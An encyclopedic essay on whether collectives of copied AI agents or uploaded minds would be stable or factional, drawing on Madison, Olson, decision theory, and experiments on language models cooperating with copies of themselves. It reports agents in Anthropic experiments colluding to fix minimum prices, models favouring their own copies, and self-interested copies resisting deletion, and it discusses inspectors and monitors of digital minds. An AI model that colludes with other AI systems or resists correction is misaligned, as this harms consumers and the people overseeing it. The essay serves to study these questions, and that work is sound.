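# Stability and factionalism in collectives of AI or uploaded minds

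## What would make a society of copied minds stable or divided

A digital mind is software that is a mind or acts like one, whether or not it is conscious. The term covers today's AI systems and also uploaded minds, or emulations, which are hypothetical software models of particular human brains that would behave as those people would. Because computers can copy software exactly, one digital mind could become thousands, all starting from the same saved state or the same model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI system). Digital minds form a collective when they communicate and act partly in common. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a collective would be more or less stable than a human society. Stability here means the ability to keep shared rules and aims through disturbance without splitting or collapsing, so even a tyranny can be stable.

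In *The Federalist 10* (1787), a newspaper essay defending the proposed United States Constitution, James Madison blamed faction for the death of popular governments everywhere. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a common passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. (For most purposes, a looser definition is enough: a sub-group whose members side with one another against the rest.) Madison saw two ways to remove the causes of faction. The first was to abolish liberty, which he thought worse than faction itself. The second was to give every citizen "the same opinions, the same passions, and the same interests", which he thought impracticable. People reason fallibly and so reach different opinions, and self-love ties those opinions to their passions. Unequal abilities also lead to unequal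 property, which Madison considered the most common and durable source of factions. Even where people have nothing substantial to quarrel over, he wrote, "the most frivolous and fanciful distinctions" have been enough to set them fighting.

Madison thought it impracticable to prevent faction by giving every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests. Copying appears to make this practicable, since two minds newly started from the same saved state have the same opinions and abilities. But some of Madison's causes of faction remain. Copies still reason fallibly, and copies that see different evidence will come to different conclusions. One copy can also control the computer on which another runs, even if their abilities are equal. Self-love is the most persistent cause. If the original wanted above everything to stay alive, then each copy wants itself to stay alive, and this shared desire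 makes two copies rivals when the hardware has room for only one. Such values are self-regarding because they refer to their holder. Impersonal values, such as the wish that a project should succeed, do not, so all the copies that have them want the same outcome. Copying a mind therefore copies its interests in Madison's sense only when its values are impersonal.

Madison thought the causes of faction could not be removed, so he proposed to control its effects by making the republic large. A large republic contains so many parties and interests that a majority will seldom share a motive to oppress anyone, and people who do share one will find it hard to recognize their strength and act together. Copying removes this variety, and a fast network makes it easy to coordinate. A society of copies might therefore have fewer factions than a human one but much less protection against a harmful impulse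 they all share.

### Four kinds of collective

How far this applies depends on how alike the members are, and fresh copies are the most alike. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, observed that a saved emulation has particular motives and loyalties, which its copies would share at first. The closest thing today is a set of AI agents (AI systems that act on their own to pursue a task) running on the same model with the same instructions.

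In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy of emulations, Hanson (2016) pointed out that a copy has its own experiences from the moment it starts running. After some years, one copy may be a lawyer and another a soldier, and their different experiences may have given them different aims, a process known as value drift. Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan, however far they have diverged. He expects members of a clan to trust one another more than people now trust their families or identical twins. Yet he also expects clans to keep their members from arguing or competing with each other, which would be unnecessary if common descent were enough to prevent conflict.

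In a society made up of copies of different minds, each clan of copies can become a political party. Hanson forecasts that most wages would go to the thousand or so most productive clans, and that shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities, causing a great deal of wasteful lobbying and upheaval. Harmony within each clan would not prevent this and might make it worse, because members who never quarrel with each other can act together as a disciplined party.

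The last kind is minds that merge, like the group minds Sotala and Valpola (2012) discussed. Once minds share thoughts directly, it becomes unclear how many separate minds there are to agree or disagree, and a faction begins to resemble one mind's inner conflict.

### What software changes

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, noted that a population copied from an AI with impersonal goals would all have the same motives and would also supply large amounts of data for predicting what its members will do. Both effects favour stability. The same paper describes two dangers. An attacker who holds an exact copy of a mind can experiment on it in private until some manipulation works, then use it on all the copies. And where anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, one vote per mind no longer works, because the side that copies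 itself fastest wins. Factions in a mixed society would then have a standing reason to race to make copies.

The power to delete minds can also either stabilise or divide a collective, depending on what its members value. A collective could remove members whose aims had drifted. Shulman imagined a superorganism, a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for its aims, in which members consent to deletion before they drift. He recognised that a self-interested copy would rather escape. The prospect of deletion would also give such a copy a very strong motive to rebel.

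A collective could also return its members to an earlier saved state. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky described a virtual environment that resets the whole community, people included, whenever some chosen feature changes, such as who holds power or which religion dominates. He found the idea disturbing because it could permanently entrench a dictator, though it could equally protect human rights permanently. A reset also restores any flaws and loyalties in the earlier state and erases what members have learned since. The ability to trigger one would give members a strong reason to fight over who controls it.

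Fast communication should make ordinary cooperation easier. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists better communication and skill transfer among the cooperative advantages of digital minds. But rumours and mistakes would spread through the same channels. An information cascade, in which each member copies earlier choices and ignores its own evidence, could be over before anyone noticed it. Better coordination also might not benefit society as a whole. Bostrom and Shulman gave the example of companies that find it easier to form a cartel and then use it to resist regulation. They also worried that members of rival factions could use the new technology to lock in their commitments at the expense of more neutral institutions.

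Speed also complicates the comparison with human societies. In Hanson's forecast, a typical emulation runs about a thousand times as fast as a human, so it experiences a century in a little over five weeks. A collective of such minds that had one upheaval per subjective century would have a good record by human standards, but it would go through about ten upheavals in a calendar year. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars and revolutions came at their historical intervals, measured in digital minds' subjective time, a human living alongside those minds would have to survive an implausible number of them.

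The ability to inspect minds directly is the change that most clearly favours stability. Human conspirators rely on others being unable to read their thoughts. Shulman proposed subjecting copies to exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observers monitored the emulation software directly. Bostrom and Shulman added the idea of a digital mind that would inspect a private computer, report only whether it found a crime, and then erase its memory of everything else. They also acknowledged that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. This kind of inspection would depend heavily on all parties trusting the inspector, and they suggested publishing its source code so that everyone could check how it works.

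Digital minds need not die or decay physically. Karnofsky counted this among the reasons their communities could be so stable, and it would at least spare them succession crises when a ruler dies. Hanson thought they might still age, because complex systems, including brains, grow inflexible as they adapt to one environment. Hanson expected emulations to fall behind younger competitors within a few subjective centuries. A society that keeps its old members running might therefore accumulate rigid elders, who could regain their flexibility only by reverting to an earlier state and losing the memories they had formed since.

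### Why agreement does not produce action

Even if copying did give every member the same interest, they might not act on it together. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested people will not act to achieve their common interest, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it, unless their group is small or something forces or separately rewards them. Elinor Ostrom wrote in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that this argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

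Olson's dictionary article *collective action* (2008) gives the reasoning for a group of identical members, such as copies. Suppose a member who acts loses an amount *c*, and the action brings the group a total benefit *b*, spread evenly over *n* members. The group gains whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but the member who acts receives only *b/n*, and so gains only when *b/n* is greater than *c*. With a million copies, a loss of 1 and a benefit of 1,000, a copy that acts loses 1 and gets back a thousandth. It does better to hold back and enjoy whatever the others provide. Since the copies are identical and reason the same way, none of them acts, even though each would have lost 1 and received 1,000 if they all had.

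The result of this calculation depends on what a member counts as a gain. A copy with impersonal values counts the whole of *b*, whoever receives it, and acts whenever the group would gain. Olson allowed that a group of altruists might act in its common interest but thought this possibility usually had no practical importance. His judgement was about humans, whereas the founders of a society of copies could choose an altruist to copy. Otherwise, they would have to rely on Olson's other remedies, compulsion and what he called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has done its share. For digital minds, the obvious incentive is computing time.

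Agents with the right motives can still work together badly. As Hanson's blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* puts it, "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a small example from the AI company's experiments on groups of its own models. In an early version of one experiment, agents running on the same model all started building a computer game together at the same time, and 18 of the 30 opened a separate line of work in the shared code under exactly the same name. They had the same goal and the same idea about how to begin, which did not help them divide the work.

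### Three ways to fail

A collective can split, its members can defect, or the whole can collapse at once. It splits when factions form and stop accepting common rules. Factions need some difference to form around, so mixtures of clans are the most at risk and fresh copies the least. But the difference may not have to be large, since Madison warned that even frivolous distinctions can divide people. A difference in job or label alone might be enough to divide two copies.

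Members can defect even in a collective without factions. A member defects when it benefits itself by harming the collective, even though all members would do better if none did this. Olson's million copies can ruin themselves this way even if they never disagree. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both cooperate. When the players are copies, each also has reason to expect the other to choose as it does.

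Collapse is the failure that sameness itself contributes to. Suppose a mind has a one in ten chance of making a disastrous choice. Among 20 people who err independently, about two will make it and the other 18 can repair the damage. The chance that all 20 err together is negligible. Twenty copies that always decide alike also make two mistakes on average, but nine times in ten nobody errs and one time in ten everybody does. Anthropic likewise concluded from its experiments that a system becomes more prone to sudden collapse if its agents all make the same bet.

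Measures that prevent one kind of failure can cause another. Mixing different minds helps protect a collective from shared mistakes, but factions can form around their differences. Frequent resets limit value drift by keeping the minds alike, which also leaves them all vulnerable to the same error or attack.

### What can count as evidence

No one has uploaded a human mind, and no one is close. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, compared with about 140,000 in an adult fruit fly and 300 in the worm *C. elegans*. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, current models can simulate entire small nervous systems, but mammal-scale brains only in simplified form. After a company's demonstration in March 2026 set off viral posts about a "fruit fly upload", Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science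 by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* objected that the posts had misunderstood the demonstration. Claims about societies of uploaded people therefore rest on economics, evolutionary theory and analogy with human groups. We can check whether the reasoning holds and the assumptions are plausible, but there are no such societies to observe yet. Bostrom and Shulman offered their propositions "very tentatively".

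AI agents already work together, sometimes in groups of thousands, and experimenters can watch them, but it is less clear how much the results show about digital minds in general. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, the swarms had between 10 and 80 members and ran for 12 hours. That is long enough for agents to get in each other's way but far too short for value drift over a lifetime, inherited grievances or a struggle over succession. The agents also lacked most of what steadies human groups. Anthropic pointed out that they had no reputation among their peers to protect, no body that could settle disputes, and no colleagues who remembered past dealings. Their quarrels may partly reflect a lack of institutions that people could build.

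Experiments that use identical models with identical prompts probably exaggerate conformity. Anthropic expects deployed agents, which have different backgrounds and developers, to vary more, though still much less than people would in the same situation. Developers also shape how their models treat others, and the models learned from human writing, so an agent that forms an alliance may be repeating a human pattern rather than finding one that suits its own circumstances. Results also become outdated quickly, and a finding about one model does not yet show how copies behave in general. Two of the five models that Anthropic tested left much of their work unmerged in the largest groups, while newer models merged most of theirs.

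The most serious difference between the AI agents in these experiments and uploaded minds is in their motives. The agents' aims come largely from their instructions, whereas an uploaded person would have a lifetime of attachments and presumably a wish to go on living. Experiments on selfishness among AI agents are therefore weak evidence about selfishness among uploads. Experiments on how many near-identical decision-makers respond to the same situation apply better to uploads, because the results depend more on the decision-makers' similarity than on their motives.

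## Whether a mind would cooperate with its own copy

Suppose someone copies a digital mind and asks each of the two copies to choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives 3 units of something it wants, such as hours of computing time. If both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, it receives 5 and the other receives nothing. Both know these payoffs and know that they are copies.

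This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the players need not be selfish to face it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that when members of a group each rationally pursue goals of any kind, they may all achieve less than if they had not done so. The dilemma disappears only when the players want the same outcome, and being copies does not guarantee that they do.

### The argument for defecting, and the replies

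In a prisoner's dilemma, a copy that considers only what its own act causes will defect. It reasons that it cannot influence the other copy's choice, and that defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Philosophers call this way of deciding causal decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) applies it to a player facing a "psychological twin", where both know that they reason in the same way. The causal reasoner still defects because its action does not affect the twin's. The twin does the same, so each receives 1. Making the copies more alike does not change this, since even two perfect copies will both defect if they reason causally.

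In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that this reasoning ignores something the players know, which is that if both are fully rational and the game treats them alike, they will reach the same answer. One therefore cannot receive 5 while the other receives nothing. That leaves 3 each or 1 each, and rational players will choose 3. Hofstadter called this superrationality. *Superrational types* (2018) formalizes the idea that superrational players choose identical strategies in a game that treats them alike. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) stresses that the players need no telepathy, since they apply the same logic to the same assumptions. They do need to know that they are both reasoning this way.

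Hofstadter had 20 friends play the game for these same payoffs in dollars, with each friend's single choice counting against all 19 others. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. The assumption that everyone would reason alike was false for his friends but would be nearly true for two fresh copies.

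Evidential decision theory supports cooperation on a weaker assumption. An evidential reasoner judges an act by what it should expect to happen, given that it has chosen that act. A copy therefore has reason to cooperate if its own cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate too, even if the other is not certain to match it.

Causal theorists reply that a copy's choice is evidence of what the other copy will do but does not influence it. David Lewis, who helped develop causal decision theory, accused evidential reasoners of "managing the news", meaning that they choose acts that indicate good outcomes instead of acts that cause them. If the other copy's choice were already in a sealed envelope, a friend who could read it would advise defecting whatever the choice was, and it seems odd to reject advice that one already knows a better-informed friend would give. Evidential theorists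 answer that pairs of copies who take this advice receive 1 each, while pairs who ignore it receive 3 each. Causal theorists respond that the копies who received 3 did better because their partners cooperated, and that any one of them could have received 5 by defecting.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid the dispute by redefining choice. On their account, a mind chooses the output of its decision procedure, so if two copies run the same procedure, the choice settles what both do. Their reasoner cooperates because "My twin and I follow the same course of reasoning—this one." They acknowledge that other theories already allowed cooperation with a twin. Their theory becomes harder to apply as copies diverge, because it is unclear when two slightly different procedures still count as the same one.

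Philosophers have not settled which decision theory is right, but a collective of copies would be affected more by which one its members follow. Copying a mind also copies its way of making decisions, so if the original reasons causally about its copies, all of them will too.

### Cooperation by correlation

An evidential reasoner's decision depends on the probability *q* that the other copy makes the same choice, assumed here to be the same whether the reasoner cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it receives 3 with probability *q* and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3*q*. If it defects, it receives 1 with probability *q* and 5 with probability 1 − *q*, for an average of 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better when 3*q* is greater than 5 − 4*q*, which happens when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, cooperating brings 2.7 on average and defecting 1.4. At 60%, cooperating brings 1.8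 and defecting 2.6.

The probability that two fresh copies with the same information make the same choice should be well above 71%. As the copies gain different experiences, it may fall below that level, and then an evidential reasoner will defect too. Cooperation that rests only on correlation would therefore be strongest just after copying and weaken over time, whereas human friendship usually takes time to grow.

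Two copies may agree often even though neither one's choice is evidence of what the other will choose. Suppose each copy cooperates nine times in ten out of habit, and chance decides the exceptions separately for each. Their choices will match 82% of the time. But a copy that defects still has a 90% chance of meeting a cooperator, so defecting brings 4.6 on average and cooperating only 2.7. An evidential reasoner's decision depends on how much more likely the other copy is to cooperate if the reasoner does.

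Copies may also share a tendency without always making the same choice. AI language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose both copies cooperate with the same probability *p*, and each chooses independently. Their average payoff is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which rises steadily from 1 when they never cooperate to 3 when they always do. A copy that sees itself as setting the tendency for both therefore has reason to cooperate every time.

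Correlation can be even more powerful in a large group. In the earlier example based on Olson's argument, a copy could give up 1 unit to bring a million copies 1,000 units in total, but it did nothing because its own share would be only a thousandth of a unit. Suppose its acting is evidence that each of the others is slightly more likely to act. With so many copies, an increase of about 0.1 percentage points in each one's probability of acting is enough to make acting worthwhile. Correlation far too weak to matter between two copies could therefore overcome Olson's problem among a million if they reason evidentially, but it would make no difference if they reason causally.

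### Cooperation by concern

Copies can also cooperate because they care about each other, even if they are causal reasoners. Suppose each copy values the other's payoff at a fraction *w* of its own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when *w* is greater than 2/3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so cooperating is better when *w* is greater than 1/4. A copy with *w* greater than 2/3 should therefore cooperate whatever the other does.

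When concern is between a quarter and two thirds, each copy does best by defecting if the other cooperates and cooperating if the other defects. Two different people might settle who cooperates by habit or temperament, with one usually giving way. Identical copies have no such differences, so they would need something external, such as a coin toss or a numbered label.

The two routes can also reinforce each other. Suppose the copies match 60% of the time and each weights the other's payoff at 0.3 of its own. Neither figure would be enough alone, but together they make cooperating worth 2.94 and defecting 2.78 to an evidential reasoner. Copies that have diverged somewhat and care only moderately about each other could therefore still cooperate.

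Copies of a mind won't necessarily cooperate just because they are identical. Correlation between their choices leads to cooperation only if they treat it as a reason to cooperate, and they may not care about each other.

### How copies can want opposite things

Two copies that agree on every fact and hold the same values can still conflict if those values are self-regarding, because "I" and "my" refer to a different mind in each. Even copies with impersonal values, who want the same project to succeed, may disagree about how to achieve it, especially if each thinks it would lead the project better.

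Most people have values of both kinds, and many attachments are hard to classify. For example, if an uploaded mother is copied, both copies want "my daughter" to thrive, and they can work together for her because they mean the same girl. But if each copy also wants to be the one who brings her up, they become rivals. An upload's attachments to other people might therefore unite its copies on some questions and divide them on others.

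The philosopher Derek Parfit gave reasons to doubt that self-regard should be as strong as it usually is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons transplanting the halves of his brain into the bodies of his two identical triplet brothers, one half into each. Each of the two people who wake up has Parfit's character and seems to remember his life. Parfit cannot be both, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim to be him. Strictly, then, he has not survived as either. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, most people would say that he had survived. Parfit thought it absurd that a second success should turn survival into something as bad as death, and he concluded that strict identity is not what matters.

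Parfit argued that what matters is a relation that one person can have to several future people. Shulman quotes his definition of this relation as "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause". Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, so it can link an old man to a childhood he no longer remembers.

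This gives a mind that is about to be copied a reason to care about both future copies, but it gives the copies less reason to care about each other. Although they share a past, neither is the other's future, and each will remember only its own experiences after the copying. Shulman noticed a similar gap in a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers Shulman counted accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. The question concerned only what Shulman calls copy-descendants, not copy-siblings who share an ancestor, so someone could be willing to use the teletransporter and still see a second copy as a rival.

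The rivalry is sharpest when the hardware has room for only one of two copies. Parfit also discussed a version of the teletransporter that leaves the original with a few days to live, and argued that dying is then nearly as good as ordinary survival because a replica will continue the same life. This argument would not console a copy that cared about its own continuation, but a copy that agreed with it might accept being the one to stop, particularly soon after copying, when it would lose little that the other did not share. Shulman's proposal for a society of self-sacrificing copies depends on minds with this kind of attitude.

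Correlation can help such copies agree on a procedure, but it does not ensure that they will keep to it. Before a lottery, they are in the same position, and both may prefer an even chance to a fight that could destroy them both. Once the result is known, the loser has a reason, which the winner lacks, to break the agreement, and their similar reasoning no longer leads them to the same act. The agreement holds only if the mind they were copied from would keep to such a plan after losing, or if someone else controls the hardware.

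Shulman noted that the original could deal with much of this in advance. If a mind A creates copies B and C and cares about them equally, it gets more of what it wants if B and C also care equally about each other. In the dilemma described above, two indifferent copies that reason causally produce a total of 2, while two that care enough about each other produce 6. A would therefore want to strengthen their concern for each other, and Shulman suggested that it could do so with psychological and educational techniques developed through experiments on copies. Even a causal reasoner has reason to do this before it copies itself, since one change made then would affect both copies.

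Timing matters because, once copying has taken place, a selfish B would like C to become more caring but has much less reason to change itself. B would also want its own later copies to care about one another, without wanting them to care about C's copies. If A failed to make B and C care about each other before copying, each one's descendants might care only about their own branch, and a society descended from one mind would consist of rival families.

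### Language models facing copies of themselves

Researchers have begun to test the correlation route by telling language models how similar another player is to them. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a single prisoner's dilemma and told them that the other player's way of reaching decisions was a certain percentage similar to their own. They also told the models that each player was trying to maximise its own points. When the prompt did not mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose from zero to 100%, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

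The payoffs in this experiment were 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 3 for defecting against a cooperator, so the calculation that gave the 5/7 threshold gives 75% here. Kundu and colleagues obtained 50% because they treated similarity differently. In their model, a player considers abandoning its present strategy, and the similarity score is the probability that the other player makes the same change rather than carrying on as before. Two defectors then have reason to switch to cooperation when the score exceeds 50%, because the expected payoff from switching is twice the score, which is then greater than the 1 they get from mutual defection. When the researchers raised the benefits of cooperation enough to lower this threshold to 20% or 10%, three of the models began cooperating at much lower scores, as the calculation predicts.

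The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated because they expected the other player to choose as they did, with concern for that player having little influence. At high similarity, up to 96% of the reasoning included superrational arguments. Arguments about the players' total welfare were mostly absent, which is unsurprising because the prompt described each player as pursuing its own points. Similarly, Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, which covered more than 200,000 decisions by seven models, that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy.

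The exceptions matter because a society of copies might be built from any of these models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, and it tended to reason about the other player as a separate decision-maker that it could not control, as a causal theorist would. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated up to 70% of the time at 80% similarity but not at all when similarity was nearly complete. The researchers took only ten samples for each decision, so the percentages are rough, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a model that always defects. These results may change as models improve. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory.

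Some models also trusted the similarity score when it was meaningless. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told them that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which had no bearing on how the other player would choose. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally recognised the score as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. An outsider could exploit this by pretending to be a copy. Real copies would need a way to verify what they share, and matching model weights would not be enough, because the same model can choose differently under different instructions.

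Cooperation was also much harder to achieve in a game with three players, although in theory a similarity of 50% should have been enough, as it was with two. The models' difficulty is a reason for caution about the Olson example, in which a tiny correlation could move a million copies to act. Members of a large group may not reason their way to cooperation even when the arithmetic favours it.

An earlier experiment had found no consistent tendency for models to favour their copies. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a game of 20 rounds in which each player received 10 points a round and could put any number of them into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally. In the first of three studies, they told models, falsely, that they were playing against themselves. Three of the four models then tended to contribute less if instructed to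 prioritise collective welfare, and more if instructed to be selfish. Long and Teplica suggest that the cooperative models may have been wary of defection. In a second study with reworded instructions, however, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 generally contributed less whenever they were told they were facing themselves.

Their third study had four instances of the same model play each game. In some games the players were told this, and in others they were told only that they were playing other AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4, when instructed to seek mutual benefit, contributed up to about 2.5 points more a round if told it was playing copies of itself. Qwen3 also contributed more when given selfish instructions, but Llama 4 with selfish instructions began defecting earlier, and GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Since the players were copies in every game, these differences came from what they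 were told about one another.

Anthropic saw a clearer failure in 2026, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose players could communicate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Repetition and communication usually help people cooperate, because a player who defects now can expect retaliation later. But if one copy finds a moment when defecting seems worthwhile, the others are likely to find the same moment. The agents were strongly correlated but apparently did not treat that as a reason to keep cooperating. Anthropic reported the result in one sentence, without the payoffs or the number of rounds, so it is a useful example but weak evidence of how often this happens.

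In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents acted as competing sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma because any seller can gain by undercutting the others. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Similar agents may therefore easily adopt a common strategy, whether it helps or harms them, and a strategy that helps them may harm everyone else.

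### Evidence from twins

Identical twins are the nearest human equivalent to copies, though a distant one. They share almost all their genes and often their upbringing, but they have never shared a mind. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged from about 11 to 83, play a prisoner's dilemma. As the researchers had predicted, the identical twins cooperated more often and for longer. This result fits both routes, since identical twins may expect each other to think alike or may care more about each other. They will also meet again after the experiment, which gives them a reason to cooperate that two copies in a single encounter would lack.

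Later work supports the correlation route more directly. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared children aged 7 to 13, including 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age. The children answered questions first on their own terms and also while trying to match their partner without discussion, and identical twins agreed more often overall than fraternal twins or the unrelated pairs. The evidence on concern is less favourable. *Using Twins to Better Understand Sibling Relationships* found, to the researchers' surprise, that identical twins did not have significantly warmer or less hostile relationships than fraternal twins or ordinary siblings. Greater likeness seems to help people anticipate each other without necessarily making them fonder of each other.

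Fresh copies of an uploaded person could anticipate each other far better than twins can, since they would share every memory up to the moment of copying. But they would have no history of dealing with each other, whereas twins who cooperate may be relying on years of favours and quarrels. A copy would have to judge its counterpart from what it knew of itself. Someone who had always been ready to cheat a stranger for a large enough gain would have good reason to distrust their own copy.

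## Shulman's proposal of self-sacrificing copies and Hanson's reply

The founders of a society of copies could choose an original that cares little which of its copies keeps running, test how the copies behave, and replace each one before experience changes it. In 2010 Shulman argued that competition would tend to produce superorganisms of this kind even if no one set out to create them.

### Why it pays to delete workers

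People's productivity varies with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and nobody works while asleep. An employer of emulations could save a worker's state at regular intervals, find the state in which it worked best, and start a fresh copy from it whenever a short task came up. When the copy finished, the employer would delete it and run the next one on the same hardware. For a longer job, a copy would first learn what the job required, and the employer would then save its trained state and use copies of that for each part of the work. Shulman thought this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

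The method uses enormous numbers of short-lived copies, so it needs minds that do not resist being deleted. Shulman thought several outlooks would lead a mind to accept deletion. Someone who shares Parfit's view of survival might regard it as no worse than waking with no memory of a party, if a copy saved the night before carries on. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies took up her projects and commitments.

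Experiments could bring larger gains than short tasks. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of its copies by different methods, make the best performer the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Some improvements would work only on the mind in which experimenters found them. The larger the share of such improvements, the greater the advantage of a group that could experiment freely.

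The tests that measure skill can also measure loyalty, so the founders could identify a saved state with motives they trusted before copying it in bulk. Experience would still change the copies' values. To limit this value drift, Shulman proposed deleting each copy after a limited time and starting again from the same state. If each copy runs for one day, no member ever has more than a day of experience that the others lack, even if the collective lasts for centuries.

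Shulman expected markets to spread such groups. Where anyone can copy a worker, owners keep making copies until wages fall to the cost of renting the hardware. Even a modest earnings advantage would then let a superorganism outbid self-concerned emulations for hardware. Suppose hardware rents for 10 an hour and a self-concerned emulation earns 10. If a superorganism's worker earns 12 on the same hardware, the superorganism can bid the rent up to 11 and still profit, and the self-concerned emulation can no longer afford to run.

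A government could forbid all this, but it would have to compete with countries that did not. Shulman assumed that an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. If one country's economy doubled every three weeks and another's every four, the first would gain a twentyfold lead within a year. Countries with bans might abandon them or fall under the influence of countries without them.

Shulman also gave a military reason. Suppose either of two powers could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. If those inhabitants were self-concerned individuals, each would face a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, the losses would be like routine daily deletions, since it could replace the lost members as it built new hardware. Regrowing from a tenth of its population would take a little over three doublings, or about ten weeks at three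 weeks each. This assumes that the saved states and the factories survive the war. Hanson forecast that emulations would fear war's destruction even if they did not fear death. But deterrence depends on each side caring about its losses, so a collective that is very stable internally could be unusually dangerous to other powers.

### Inspectors from both sides

A government could use the same method to fill its army, civil service and police with billions of copies of one saved state, replacing each copy before it had time to form new loyalties. Shulman remarked that there might be one such official for every other resident. He thought this force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or maintain permanent totalitarianism.

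Two states run by different superorganisms would still distrust each other. If they wanted a treaty to restrict a dangerous technology, each would need to inspect the other, but neither would want foreign inspectors to take its military secrets home. Shulman proposed that joint teams of copies from both sides monitor both territories. A team would run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering, and all members would examine the same sensor feeds. Each member would have its own way of alerting the outside world, so one side's inspectors could not suppress the other's warning. Messages would be short and public, which would leave little room for coded information. The states would also regularly reset the team to a saved version, so that inspectors forgot whatever else they had seen.

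Under this arrangement, each state relies mainly on its own copies and on software it can check. Hanson described a similar device, called a safe, for private disputes. Two emulations each put a short-lived copy into the safe, one copy shows the other its secret evidence, and only a yes or no comes out. The emulation with the evidence can then prove that the other would agree if it knew the facts.

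Shulman's brief sketch of the joint teams leaves some problems unsolved. Somebody has to own the computer that runs the team, and the other side must be able to confirm that it runs the published program. An inspector could raise a false alarm to give its own state an excuse for war, and the evidence that would expose the lie might be secret. Inspectors who forget each visit will also miss a slow build-up unless they keep a record, which could leak.

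Shulman hoped that more superorganisms could join until the arrangement became a singleton, meaning a world order able to control competition everywhere. Its members would need only a way to check that the others were keeping their promises, even if their values differed. Without a singleton, he feared, rivals would have to adopt any alteration that raised output, even at the risk of insanity or changed values.

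### Why bodies made of clones need policing

In the abstract of a 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman compared software superorganisms to social insects and multicellular life. Biologists explain self-sacrifice in such groups with Hamilton's rule, which *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* writes as *rb* > *c*. A gene for helping spreads when this inequality holds, where *c* is the reproduction the helper loses, *b* is the reproduction the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the probability that they share a given gene by descent. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene that makes its bearer give up one offspring to help a sibling spreads only if the sibling gains more than two.

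Clones have a relatedness of 1, so the rule reduces to *b* > *c*. This is also the condition for an action to benefit Olson's group as a whole. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) explains that a cell in a clonal body does as well for its genes by helping another cell reproduce as by reproducing. This is why most of the body's cells can give up any chance of founding a new organism.

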